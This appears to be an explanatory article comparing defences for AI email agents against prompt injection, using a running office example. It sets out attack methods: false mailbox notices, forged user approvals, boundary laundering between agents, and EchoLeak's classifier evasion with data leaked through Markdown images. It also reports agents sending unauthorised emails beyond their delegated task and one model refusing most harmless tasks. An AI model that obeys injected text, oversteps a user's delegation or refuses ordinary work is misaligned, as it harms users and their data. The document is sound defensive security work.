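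A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted text. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. For example, if the agent learns the user's name on the messaging service Slack, the model might propose restricting Slack messages to that name.

A solver, which is a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold, compares the old rules $P$ with the new ones $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

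$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A rule change needs no approval if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. Any other change must be approved, either by a person or through a setting chosen in advance. An email that fools the rule-writing model therefore can't add a permission without that approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo test, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a similar test called ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful. To simulate a careless user, the approver in these tests accepted every request for more permissions, so a careful approver might do better still. Only 6% of changes to the rules on AgentDojo needed approval, so reviewing them wouldn't take much of a person's time.

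*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing such rules by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead the system to loosen its rules. The solver resolves the second problem only if the approver sometimes refuses approval.

The false-notice attack succeeded in 26.7% of trials against Progent, a much higher rate than in the standard tests. This may be partly because Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from giving the user a false answer. A false answer was the attack's goal in 120 of the 480 trials, and with no defence the attack succeeded in 95 of those. These cases could account for most of the 128 attacks that got past Progent, though Wu and colleagues don't break the figure down by goal. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions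 the task needs. For example, if Mara asks the agent to forward mail, a false notice might cause it to forward the wrong message.

### Checking the claim against the mailbox

Wu and colleagues built EmailStateGuard, which makes two checks. The first compares the email's claim about the mailbox with the mail service's records, which the guard retrieves over an authenticated connection. For example, if an email says that storage is full, the guard looks up how much space is in use. It blocks the action if the claim conflicts with the records.

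If the claim is true, the guard checks whether the proposed tool, recipient and scope fit the user's task and make sense as a response to it. A full mailbox may justify telling Mara she needs more space, but not forwarding her mail to an unknown address as a "backup".

| Defence | What it relies on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.5% |
| Four general prompt defences, including delimiters and datamarking | The model's distrust of email text | 71.3% to 72.9% |
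| Two general detectors that use a language model | Signs of an injection in the email | 70.2% to 71.0% |
| Detector for unverified mailbox claims | A warning to the agent | 69.6% |
| Instruction to distrust mailbox claims | The model's obedience to the instruction | 60.6% |
| AlignmentCheck | A match between the agent's reasoning and the user's goal | 37.5% |
| Progent | Rules about which tool calls the task needs | 26.7% |
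| EmailStateGuard | The mail service's own records, and the user's task | 0% |

The score of zero is a strong result against this attack, but Wu and colleagues built the guard after designing the attack, so they knew exactly which false premise it used. They report no trial in which the attacker knew about the guard and tried to get around it. They also don't report how often the guard blocks legitimate work, which matters because a guard that blocked everything would also have scored zero.

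The 480 trials also overstate the evidence, because the team tested 120 different emails four times each. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 480 independent trials would put the true success rate below about 0.6%, but with 120 independent emails the limit is about 2.5%. Neither limit applies to attacks designed to get past the guard.

Such an attacker might give a reason that the mail service can't check. Mara's stranger already does this by claiming in the invoice that a new supplier needs a bank statement to open an account. That claim has nothing to do with the state of her mailbox, so the guard's first check would have nothing to compare. Her safety would then depend on whether the second check detected that the action fell outside her request.

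An attacker might also try to forge the evidence. The guard searches the mailbox for delivery-failure notices. These normally arrive as emails, which outsiders can imitate, so the guard must confirm that a notice came from the mail system. An attacker could also make a storage warning true by sending enough large messages. The second check might still stop the harmful action, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

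For these reasons, Mara shouldn't expect to install EmailStateGuard and get a 0% attack rate. She can copy its method by having the software check each important claim against a record that outsiders can't change. For an accounts office, those records are mostly the supplier list, the purchase orders and the payment ledger.

### Why the detectors missed it

The best detector in LLMail-Inject flagged nearly every attack. The detectors that Wu and colleagues tried lowered the attack success rate by only two to four percentage points, but they used different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact.

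A detector looks for features that distinguish attacks from ordinary mail. But real mail systems send storage warnings and delivery failure notices, and real administrators ask people to fix things. A false notice can use the same words as a true one, and the detector can't tell them apart without consulting the mail service. Four widely downloaded spam and phishing filters had the same trouble, flagging only between 6 and 11 of the 120 attack emails.

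The test also limited the effect of the detector for unverified mailbox claims. When that detector found a high risk, the software added a warning above the email but still gave the agent the whole email. The 69.6% therefore partly measures whether the agent heeded the warning. Blocking those emails might have worked better, but it could also have stopped real notices from the mail system.

A filter can score well on openly hostile text and still fail here. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's text classifier, caught 97.5% of English-language jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested it and its predecessor on 8,400 business emails, in pairs that differed by a single clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the recipient's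 assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine.

The older classifier had an AUROC of 0.43 and the newer one 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The low scores are less damning because Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit jailbreaks, and these emails contained none. The classifiers also received only the email, with no information about what the user had authorised.

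### When the user says "do what this email asks"

Sometimes a user wants the agent to follow instructions in an email. For example, Mara might tell the agent to do a list of jobs that her manager emailed her. Searching that email for instructions would not help detect an attack, because the email is supposed to contain them. The agent has to decide which instructions Mara has agreed to.

Shi and colleagues use this situation as their main example. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with a particular subject line. Progent's first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. Alice's tasks are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and use Slack, and the approver accepts them. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox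 to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, and adding one would need another approval, so the software blocks the attempt.

This works because the user named one sender and one message. The approver must still judge whether Alice's list is genuine. If an attacker had taken over her account, they could use the list to request the harmful permission, and an approver who trusted Alice would probably grant it. Mara's original standing order is worse because it names no sender.

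Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the usual distinction between instructions and data is the wrong one for such cases. In their example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real. They argue that keeping untrusted text from choosing actions would also prevent the agent from acting on a genuine approval.

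Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow their alternative from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory judges whether it is right to share information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Mara may send the bank statement to the firm's accountant because of his role and the firm's agreement with him. Sending the same file to an unknown supplier would break the norms for sharing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to any action an agent takes.

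Another test measured whether models respect the limits of a user's request. The system prompt let an assistant send email when appropriate. The assistant was supposed to send a message if the user asked it to reply, but not if the user asked only for a summary.

| Model | Asked to reply | Asked only to summarise, email claims prior authorisation | Asked only to summarise, no such claim |
|---|---|---|---|
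| Llama 3.3 70B | over 97% sent | 54.0% sent | 49.8% sent |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | over 99% sent | 88.2% sent | 85.1% sent |

The false claim of authority made little difference. Both models often sent a reply that the user hadn't asked for, and SecAlign, a version of Llama trained against injection, did so far more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training may have been designed for a simpler threat. Mara therefore can't assume that a model with good injection scores will also do only what she asked.

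### The argument that an agent can't avoid both kinds of error

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better judgement alone can't solve this problem. Their argument has five steps.

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, such as who authorised it.
2. An attacker can write an email claiming whatever facts would make the action appropriate.
3. The agent can verify some claims but not all of them. There can therefore be a genuine request and an attack that look identical to it, with the same verified evidence and the same unverified text.
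4. The agent can choose only on the basis of what it observes, so it must act with the same probability in both situations.
5. If it is more willing to act, it will carry out more attacks. If it is less willing, it will block more genuine requests.

Suppose a company writes that Mara agreed by phone to send it a bank statement. In one case she did, and in the other a stranger has made up the call. The agent sees the same email both times and has no record of her phone calls. If $p$ is the probability that it sends the statement, then

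$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{carries out the attack}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the genuine request}} = 1$$

At least one of these probabilities must be a half or more. An agent that always makes the same choice on the same evidence will always be wrong in one of the two cases. A more intelligent model wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't contain the information it needs.

The mathematics is simple and correct. The weak point is the third step, which assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown it for every deployment. They argue that such pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is a plausible prediction but not part of the proof.

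The best reply to this argument comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves, who explain that the theorem doesn't apply if a trusted source can tell the agent whether the action is appropriate, because the two situations then no longer look the same. Mara is such a source for her own phone calls. The agent can hold the bank statement and ask her, accepting a short delay instead of choosing between two errors. The argument is therefore much stronger against an agent that must decide everything alone than against one that can look things up or ask. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's answer is that each method of verification covers only some claims, and an attacker can keep inventing others.

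The two errors also differ in cost. Let $q$ be the share of such requests that are attacks, $L$ the loss from an attack, and $D$ the cost of holding up a genuine request. The agent does better by acting only if $qL < (1-q)D$, which gives

$$q < \frac{D}{L + D}$$

If a delay costs the firm £20 and a leaked bank statement costs £20,000, the agent should act without checking only if fewer than about one in 1,000 requests for a statement are attacks. Mara can forbid the agent to send bank statements to new addresses and accept that an honest supplier will occasionally have to wait. A mistake in a reply confirming a meeting might cost so little that checking isn't worth the trouble.

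### How much of the danger a check could remove

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write attack emails to an assistant that ran on the same model and whose user hadn't authorised it to send anything. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for their original fixed emails. Its best emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

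Most often, the attacker added what looked like an earlier message from the user giving permission, and the assistant treated it as the user's own words. Many email systems could check whether the user really sent such a message, because a mail server like Mara's has a record of what she sent. The software would have to look for the message in her sent mail, since a quotation inside another email can be forged. The 96.7% therefore shows how badly an agent can do without this check, but it is little help in estimating how many attacks would still succeed with it.

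Attacks that rely only on persuasion are harder to verify. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave if nobody replies. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to use such arguments and invent no approvals, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. They treat that figure with caution because the attacker didn't always follow these instructions.

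Agents can also take unauthorised actions without any attack. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a job the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and also to write to someone outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

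Showing the model a user's ordinary requests also helped. In another 300 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, but only 7.0% after it had seen some legitimate requests from the same sender. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless requests for a while to make a later harmful one look normal.

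Mara should therefore specify whose requests the agent may follow, what kinds of action those requests may involve, and what the agent must never do based on an email alone. She might let it answer payment queries from suppliers that have an open purchase order, but forbid it to send bank documents or change payment details. GPT-5.2's 12% figure is a good reason to put those two bans in the rule checker as well as in the prompt.

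## Separating the model that reads from the part that acts

A check on proposed actions has to catch every bad proposal the agent makes. Developers can also design the system so that a stranger's text can't cause an action to be proposed. The system may then take values from an email, such as an invoice number or amount, but only the user's request determines which actions can run.

Mara's system already has two parts, but this doesn't protect her, because the acting agent takes its instructions from the summary.

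### From two models to labelled values

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design separates the agent's control flow (which actions it takes, and in what order) from its handling of untrusted data.

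Suppose Mara asks the assistant to summarise the latest invoice and send the summary to her manager. The privileged model requests three steps: fetch the invoice, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the result to the manager. Ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as `summary_1`, and the privileged model sees only that name. The stranger's text could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't make the privileged model open the bank statement, because that model never reads it.

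But the stranger can still influence the values. If Mara asks the assistant to send a file to the address in an email, the quarantined model has to extract the address, which the email's writer chose.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) turned separation into a general principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes several ways to build such agents, all of which restrict what the agent can do. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models.

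Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. It keeps Willison's two models and adds protection for the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on CaMeL, describes how the software labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, then checks those labels before each tool call.

### CaMeL on one of Mara's requests

Suppose Mara tells the agent, "Our accountant has emailed to ask for the latest bank statement. Send it to the address in his email." The stranger's invoice also contains a request for a bank statement, and the mail search returns it first.

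1. **The privileged model writes the plan.** It sees Mara's words and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. Its plan is a short program:

```
email = find_email("request for the latest bank statement")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should it go?", email)
statement = get_latest_file("bank statements")
send_email(to=address, attachment=statement)
```

2. **An interpreter runs the plan.** The interpreter is ordinary software that carries out the program line by line. It fetches the stranger's invoice and stores it as `email`, without showing it to the privileged model.
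3. **The quarantined model extracts the address.** It returns the stranger's address. If the invoice also asks for Mara's mail to be deleted, nothing happens, because no line of the plan deletes mail.
4. **The interpreter labels the values.** The address has the stranger's email as its source. The statement comes from the firm's files, and its permitted readers are Mara and the accountant.
5. **A policy checks the send step.** A policy in CaMeL is a small Python function that receives the proposed call, its values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". Under Mara's policy, everyone who receives a file must be one of its permitted readers. The stranger isn't, so the interpreter doesn't send the statement.

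The fixed plan and the policy stop different attacks. The plan prevents the stranger from adding a step, but it already included sending the statement. Without a policy, the interpreter would have followed the plan exactly and sent the statement to the stranger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an injected email can't change a message's subject or body but does supply the recipient's address. That address is still labelled untrusted when the policy checks it.

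The policy also blocks some honest requests. If the accountant writes from a new address that isn't on the list of permitted readers, Mara has to add it before the statement can go out.

Garby, Gordon and Sands also found a flaw in CaMeL's labelling, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge it in their own version of the software. Suppose a plan sets the variable `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, `urgent` keeps its original value and its trusted label, even though the email determined the result. Relying on that label could therefore lead to a wrong policy decision.

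### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, the standard test on which Shi and colleagues also tried Progent. They divided the tools among specialised agents, with an orchestrator agent that assigned their tasks. They then ran 949 attacks on each model, and separately measured how many of 97 harmless tasks the agents completed. They enforced no policies, so the results measure the effect of the fixed plans alone.

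| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

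For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL removed almost all of a serious risk but roughly halved the number of tasks the agents could complete. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 13 percentage points for no measurable security gain, since no attack had worked on it without CaMeL. But the attacks weren't tailored to any of these models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as immunity. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test with attacks. With refusals excluded, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

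Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL commits to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step if it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. The privileged model also needs a description of the form each tool's result will take, which the developer has to write in advance.

CaMeL did much worse on AgentDyn, a test whose 60 tasks require agents to replan as they work. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), it completed none of them with any of four models. Those models are older than GPT-5.5, so newer ones might do better, but CaMeL suits routine jobs much more than open-ended ones.

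CaMeL was also significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters in another run on AgentDojo, described in *ToolFence* (2026). CaMeL needs a model call to write the program and more calls to the quarantined model whenever it has to interpret free text, and each call uses tokens.

### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the table all used the same route, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, one that read a database and one that sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider as well.

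The instruction didn't change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and included the extra email in its own plan. The hand-over in Mara's system fails in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if such a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change what the system does.

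Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. No attack in the test succeeded against it. The last column of the table shows how much it reduced the number of completed tasks. Mara would need both programs to support the two inputs and the labels, which is harder when the programs come from different suppliers.

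### FIDES and information-flow labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that chooses each step as it goes. Information-flow control means labelling data and restricting where it may go according to the labels. FIDES uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. If software combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

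$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

For example, if only Mara and the accountant may read the bank statement, and only Mara and the stranger may read the invoice, then only Mara may read a summary of both. The summary is trusted only if both documents are trusted.

The software applies two rules to tool calls. A consequential call must come from a trusted context, and a message may go only to people permitted to read its contents. But once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the first rule blocks nearly all useful work.

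FIDES therefore hides untrusted fields in variables and leaves the trusted ones visible. When the next step depends on something hidden, FIDES can ask a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed form. If Mara wants the agent to add meetings to her calendar, the quarantined model can say whether an email proposes one by answering yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer from an untrusted source because it carries little information. A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice of four actions carries at most two. The stranger can influence which option the agent picks but can't add an option to the list.

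Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

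The task columns show completion rates without an attack. The policies stopped the attacks even for the ordinary agent, but also stopped much of its legitimate work. Hiding the untrusted fields recovered a good part of that work, except on travel tasks. FIDES completed more travel tasks with a better model, reaching 68% with OpenAI's o1.

The zeros exclude attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes, 20 against the ordinary agent with policies and three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues removed these after inspection because the software had blocked the action, the policies allowed it, or the attack had changed only some text. An attack that falsified a summary would fall into the last group. The researchers also left the fixed-form answers out of this test because few of its tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

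### A reader and an actor in OpenClaw

CaMeL and FIDES need special software to run the plan or track the labels. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a simpler division on attacks from LLMail-Inject. They first ran 22,899 different emails from the contest's first phase against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues had measured a 47.0% attack success rate against the same model when they replayed contest attacks. The rates probably differ so much because the teams selected different attacks and used different agents.

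Cheng and Tsao then divided the work between two agents. The reader received the email, and its only tool stored a summary. The actor could send email but received only that summary. The reader wrote the summary in JSON, a text format with named fields, using fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and action items. Cheng and Tsao reran the 649 successful attacks on the full design and on each half of it.

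| Design | Attacks that worked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100%, by selection |
| Single agent with JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-text summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the agent in two made much more difference than formatting the summary as JSON. JSON alone helped least against attempts to find a figure in one email and send it out, 28.3% of which still succeeded. With two agents, none did.

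Part of the improvement may be due to chance. Models don't respond identically every time, so some emails that fooled the single agent once would have failed on a second try even without a defence. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 649 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. That limit applies only to attacks like these, which nobody had adapted to pass through a summary.

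The most useful finding for Mara is that injected content reached 63.7% of the JSON summaries in the full design. A validator searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but Cheng and Tsao let every summary through to count these leaks. The attacks therefore failed because the actor didn't act on the injected content. Separating the reader from the actor guarantees that the reader can't send email, but the actor could still follow a stranger's request.

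The actor in the experiment also had little reason to obey an injected instruction, because the contest's users asked for summaries and answers to questions. Mara's acting agent, however, has standing instructions to carry out action items. An item such as "send the latest bank statement to the sender" would fit the JSON format, and the validator would miss it because it contains no address or suspicious phrase. She should remove the action-item and free-text fields from anything the acting agent reads, and keep only fields with a narrow form, such as a date, an amount or a category from a fixed list.

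### Passing on only the data a task needs

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, January 2026) applies the same idea to every tool result. Before a tool runs, a language model specifies what data the agent expects, what format that data should have, and what limits its values should fall within. When the result arrives, the model extracts the data that fits and discards the rest. If Mara's agent needs an invoice's due date, it receives a date and none of the surrounding text.

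This doesn't work when the agent needs a whole passage, for instance to summarise it. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second module that shows the passage to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module either rejects the passage or asks the model to remove the words that prompted the call. They tested the two modules together on AgentDojo, using the attack that worked best against undefended agents.

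| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.45% | 0.53% | 61.86% | 48.45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.23% | 0.00% | 49.48% | 28.87% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.82% | 0.11% | 83.51% | 45.36% |

The method is easy to add because it needs no training or special interpreter. But the extraction model reads the stranger's text, so the low attack rates depend on its judgement. Yu and colleagues tested no attacks designed to fool it. The second module would be awkward in an accounts office, where an honest request for a reply could prompt a tool call. Used alone, that module reduced Qwen3's completion rate to 42.27% because it often removed information the task needed.

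### Checking where sensitive values came from

ROPE, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, lets the agent read mail and change its plan freely. It restricts only the sensitive values in a tool call, such as a recipient or a bank account number.

1. Before deployment, the developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, with its sensitive values and a default rule for where each may come from.
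2. For each task, a language model called the router reads the user's request and other trusted information, but no mail. It adjusts the rules to fit the request.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software records the source of everything the agent reads.
4. Before a tool runs, the software looks for each guarded value in the sources that its rule accepts. If the value isn't there, the software blocks the call.

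A rule can accept values from the user's request, from an authenticated sender the user named, or from the user's own protected records. If Mara asks the agent to send a report to the address in her accountant's email, the agent may use an address from his authenticated message but not one that appears only in the stranger's invoice. The whole value must match, so a trusted mention of notevil.com doesn't authorise evil.com.

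Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can never pass an origin rule, however the attacker words it. The proof assumes that the mail system authenticates senders correctly and that the developer's list is complete. It doesn't cover values the rules leave unrestricted, such as the body of an email.

On AgentDyn, ROPE held attack success to 0.2–0.3% across four models and kept up to 84% of the harmless tasks that undefended agents completed. The results for GPT-4o-mini show how many harmless tasks agents failed to complete under other designs.

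| Defence | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| ROPE | 36.7% |
| DRIFT, which compares actions with a predicted plan | 18.3% |
| PFI, which hides untrusted content from the planner | 15.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% |

Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 49.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which software repeatedly rewrote each injection against the running defence. These barely changed the attack success rate against ROPE, but with the model Qwen3-235B they raised the rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. These tests provide better evidence than a fixed set of attacks, although Ma and colleagues were testing their own defence, ROPE.

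The results depend on a capable router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, and when they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, attack success rose to 5.8% because that model loosened the rules too often. Forbidding routers to loosen the default rules cut the rate to zero, but the agents with cheaper routers then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of harmless tasks.

### What a stranger can still do

A stranger can put a wrong amount or account number in an invoice without writing any instruction. The value has the right format, and CaMeL would label its source correctly, but neither shows whether the value is true. Yu and colleagues concede that their method would accept a false email address for a doctor the user wanted to pay. Mara's software still has to check such values against the firm's own records.

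Attackers can also use a free field to send something harmful to a legitimate recipient. Across all the models and both benchmarks, 51 of the fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE, 21 of them in this way. In one, the user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the article led the agent to send her a phishing link as well. The recipient passed the check because the user had named her.

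**Misleading summaries.** A quarantined model can still follow instructions in an email to write an empty or slanted summary, as Costa and colleagues point out. This doesn't let the stranger trigger any new action by the agent, but Mara may act on what she reads. In 23 of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which ROPE doesn't check.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the right steps depended on what the agent read in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks. A strict design has to block many of these tasks. ROPE blocked payment of an electricity bill because the supplier's account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have written it. There was no attack in that test, but the software could not distinguish the real number from a forged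 one. Mara would have the same problem with every new supplier's first invoice.

### Choosing how far to separate them

The choice depends on how much of the job Mara can specify before anyone opens the mail.

- If the system can't do anything consequential, it needs no split. A model that only shows Mara a summary can work alone, as long as the display blocks images and links.
- If she can write down all the steps in advance, she should use a full split. The part that acts never reads the email, and a policy checks any value that comes from one.
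- If she can list the possible actions but the email determines which one applies, she should use a partial split. The reading model picks from the fixed list, and the software checks the origin of recipients, account numbers and other sensitive values.
- If the email could call for any action at all, no split will make the job safe to automate. A person should decide what to do.

| Mara's job | Split | Why |
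|---|---|---|
| Show her a summary of the day's mail | None | The model has no action to trigger |
| Send the monthly bank statement to the accountant | Full | She knows every step and the recipient |
| Sort mail and draft answers to payment queries | Partial | The email selects one of a few known actions |
| Carry out whatever action items arrive | None is enough | The stranger would be choosing the steps |

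Mara's original standing order is the job in the last row, so she should replace it with separate orders for the routine parts, starting with the payment queries.

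## Controlling what other systems do with the output

A reading model that only shows Mara a summary has no tools for a stranger to misuse. It can still leak her data, because another program always receives the model's text and may act on it in ways she never asked for.

### How text becomes an action

Mara's browser normally requests an image as soon as it displays a summary containing the image's web address, and whoever owns the server can read the full address in the request. If a stranger's email has led the model to add a line from a private message to the end of an address on the stranger's server, the browser sends him that line without Mara clicking anything or the model calling a tool.

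A link usually leaks data only when someone clicks it, but many chat programs automatically open every link to fetch a title and picture for a preview, so a summary posted in a team chat can leak data without a click. A workflow program may run each line marked as an action item, another agent may read a sentence in the summary as a command, and Mara's acting agent does both.

This fault is generally called improper output handling. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as passing a model's output to other components without enough validation or cleaning. People who can influence what a model reads can influence what it writes. OWASP therefore compares the fault to giving users indirect access to extra functions, and in Mara's system those users include anyone who knows her email address.

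OWASP's examples of unsafe output handling include running a model's output as a system command, building a file path from it, and inserting it into a web page where the browser treats it as code. OWASP advises developers to treat the output like text from any other user, checking it and then converting it into a form that the next program won't run as a command. For example, if a model supplies a value for a database search, a parameterised query keeps the database from executing that value as part of the query.

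Improper output handling differs from excessive agency, which concerns an agent's tools and permissions. Mara's reading model has no tools, so reviewing its permissions would not reveal the fault, which is in the programs that receive its summary.

In the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the changes by the security company Invicti, attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other risks. The entry now also covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. The ranking was based three-quarters on a community vote and one-quarter on 6,639 classified incidents. It is a poor guide to how much damage improper output handling could do in a particular system, as Microsoft's Copilot shows.

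### EchoLeak

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later analysed the attack from public information and proposed defences.

To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the company's mail, files, internal sites and chats, then places what it finds in the model's context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, but its search also covers mail from outsiders. Copilot couldn't send email, so the attacker needed another way to get data out.

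The attacker first needed Copilot's search to select his email. Ravia's team wrote a long email with sections on topics employees might ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. Such search systems usually split a long document into pieces and compare each piece with the question, so each extra topic made the email more likely to match a question. The team didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in their demonstration it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

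Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier that screened content for injected instructions. The team worded its instructions as a request to the employee who received the email, without mentioning an assistant or an AI, and the classifier let the message through. Ravia points out that such an email is inherently hard to detect because its instructions could easily be meant for a person.

The second safeguard removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple markup language in which a link's address can either directly follow the linked words or appear elsewhere in the text, connected to them by a label. Microsoft's filter recognised only the first form, so the team had Copilot use the second, with the most sensitive information in its context attached to the end of the address. The attack now worked, but only if the employee clicked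 the link.

An image removed the need for a click because the browser would try to load it automatically. Markdown writes images almost exactly as it writes links, and the filter missed the same variant for images. This third failure was mainly the lack of a safeguard, since the display would try to load any image the filter missed.

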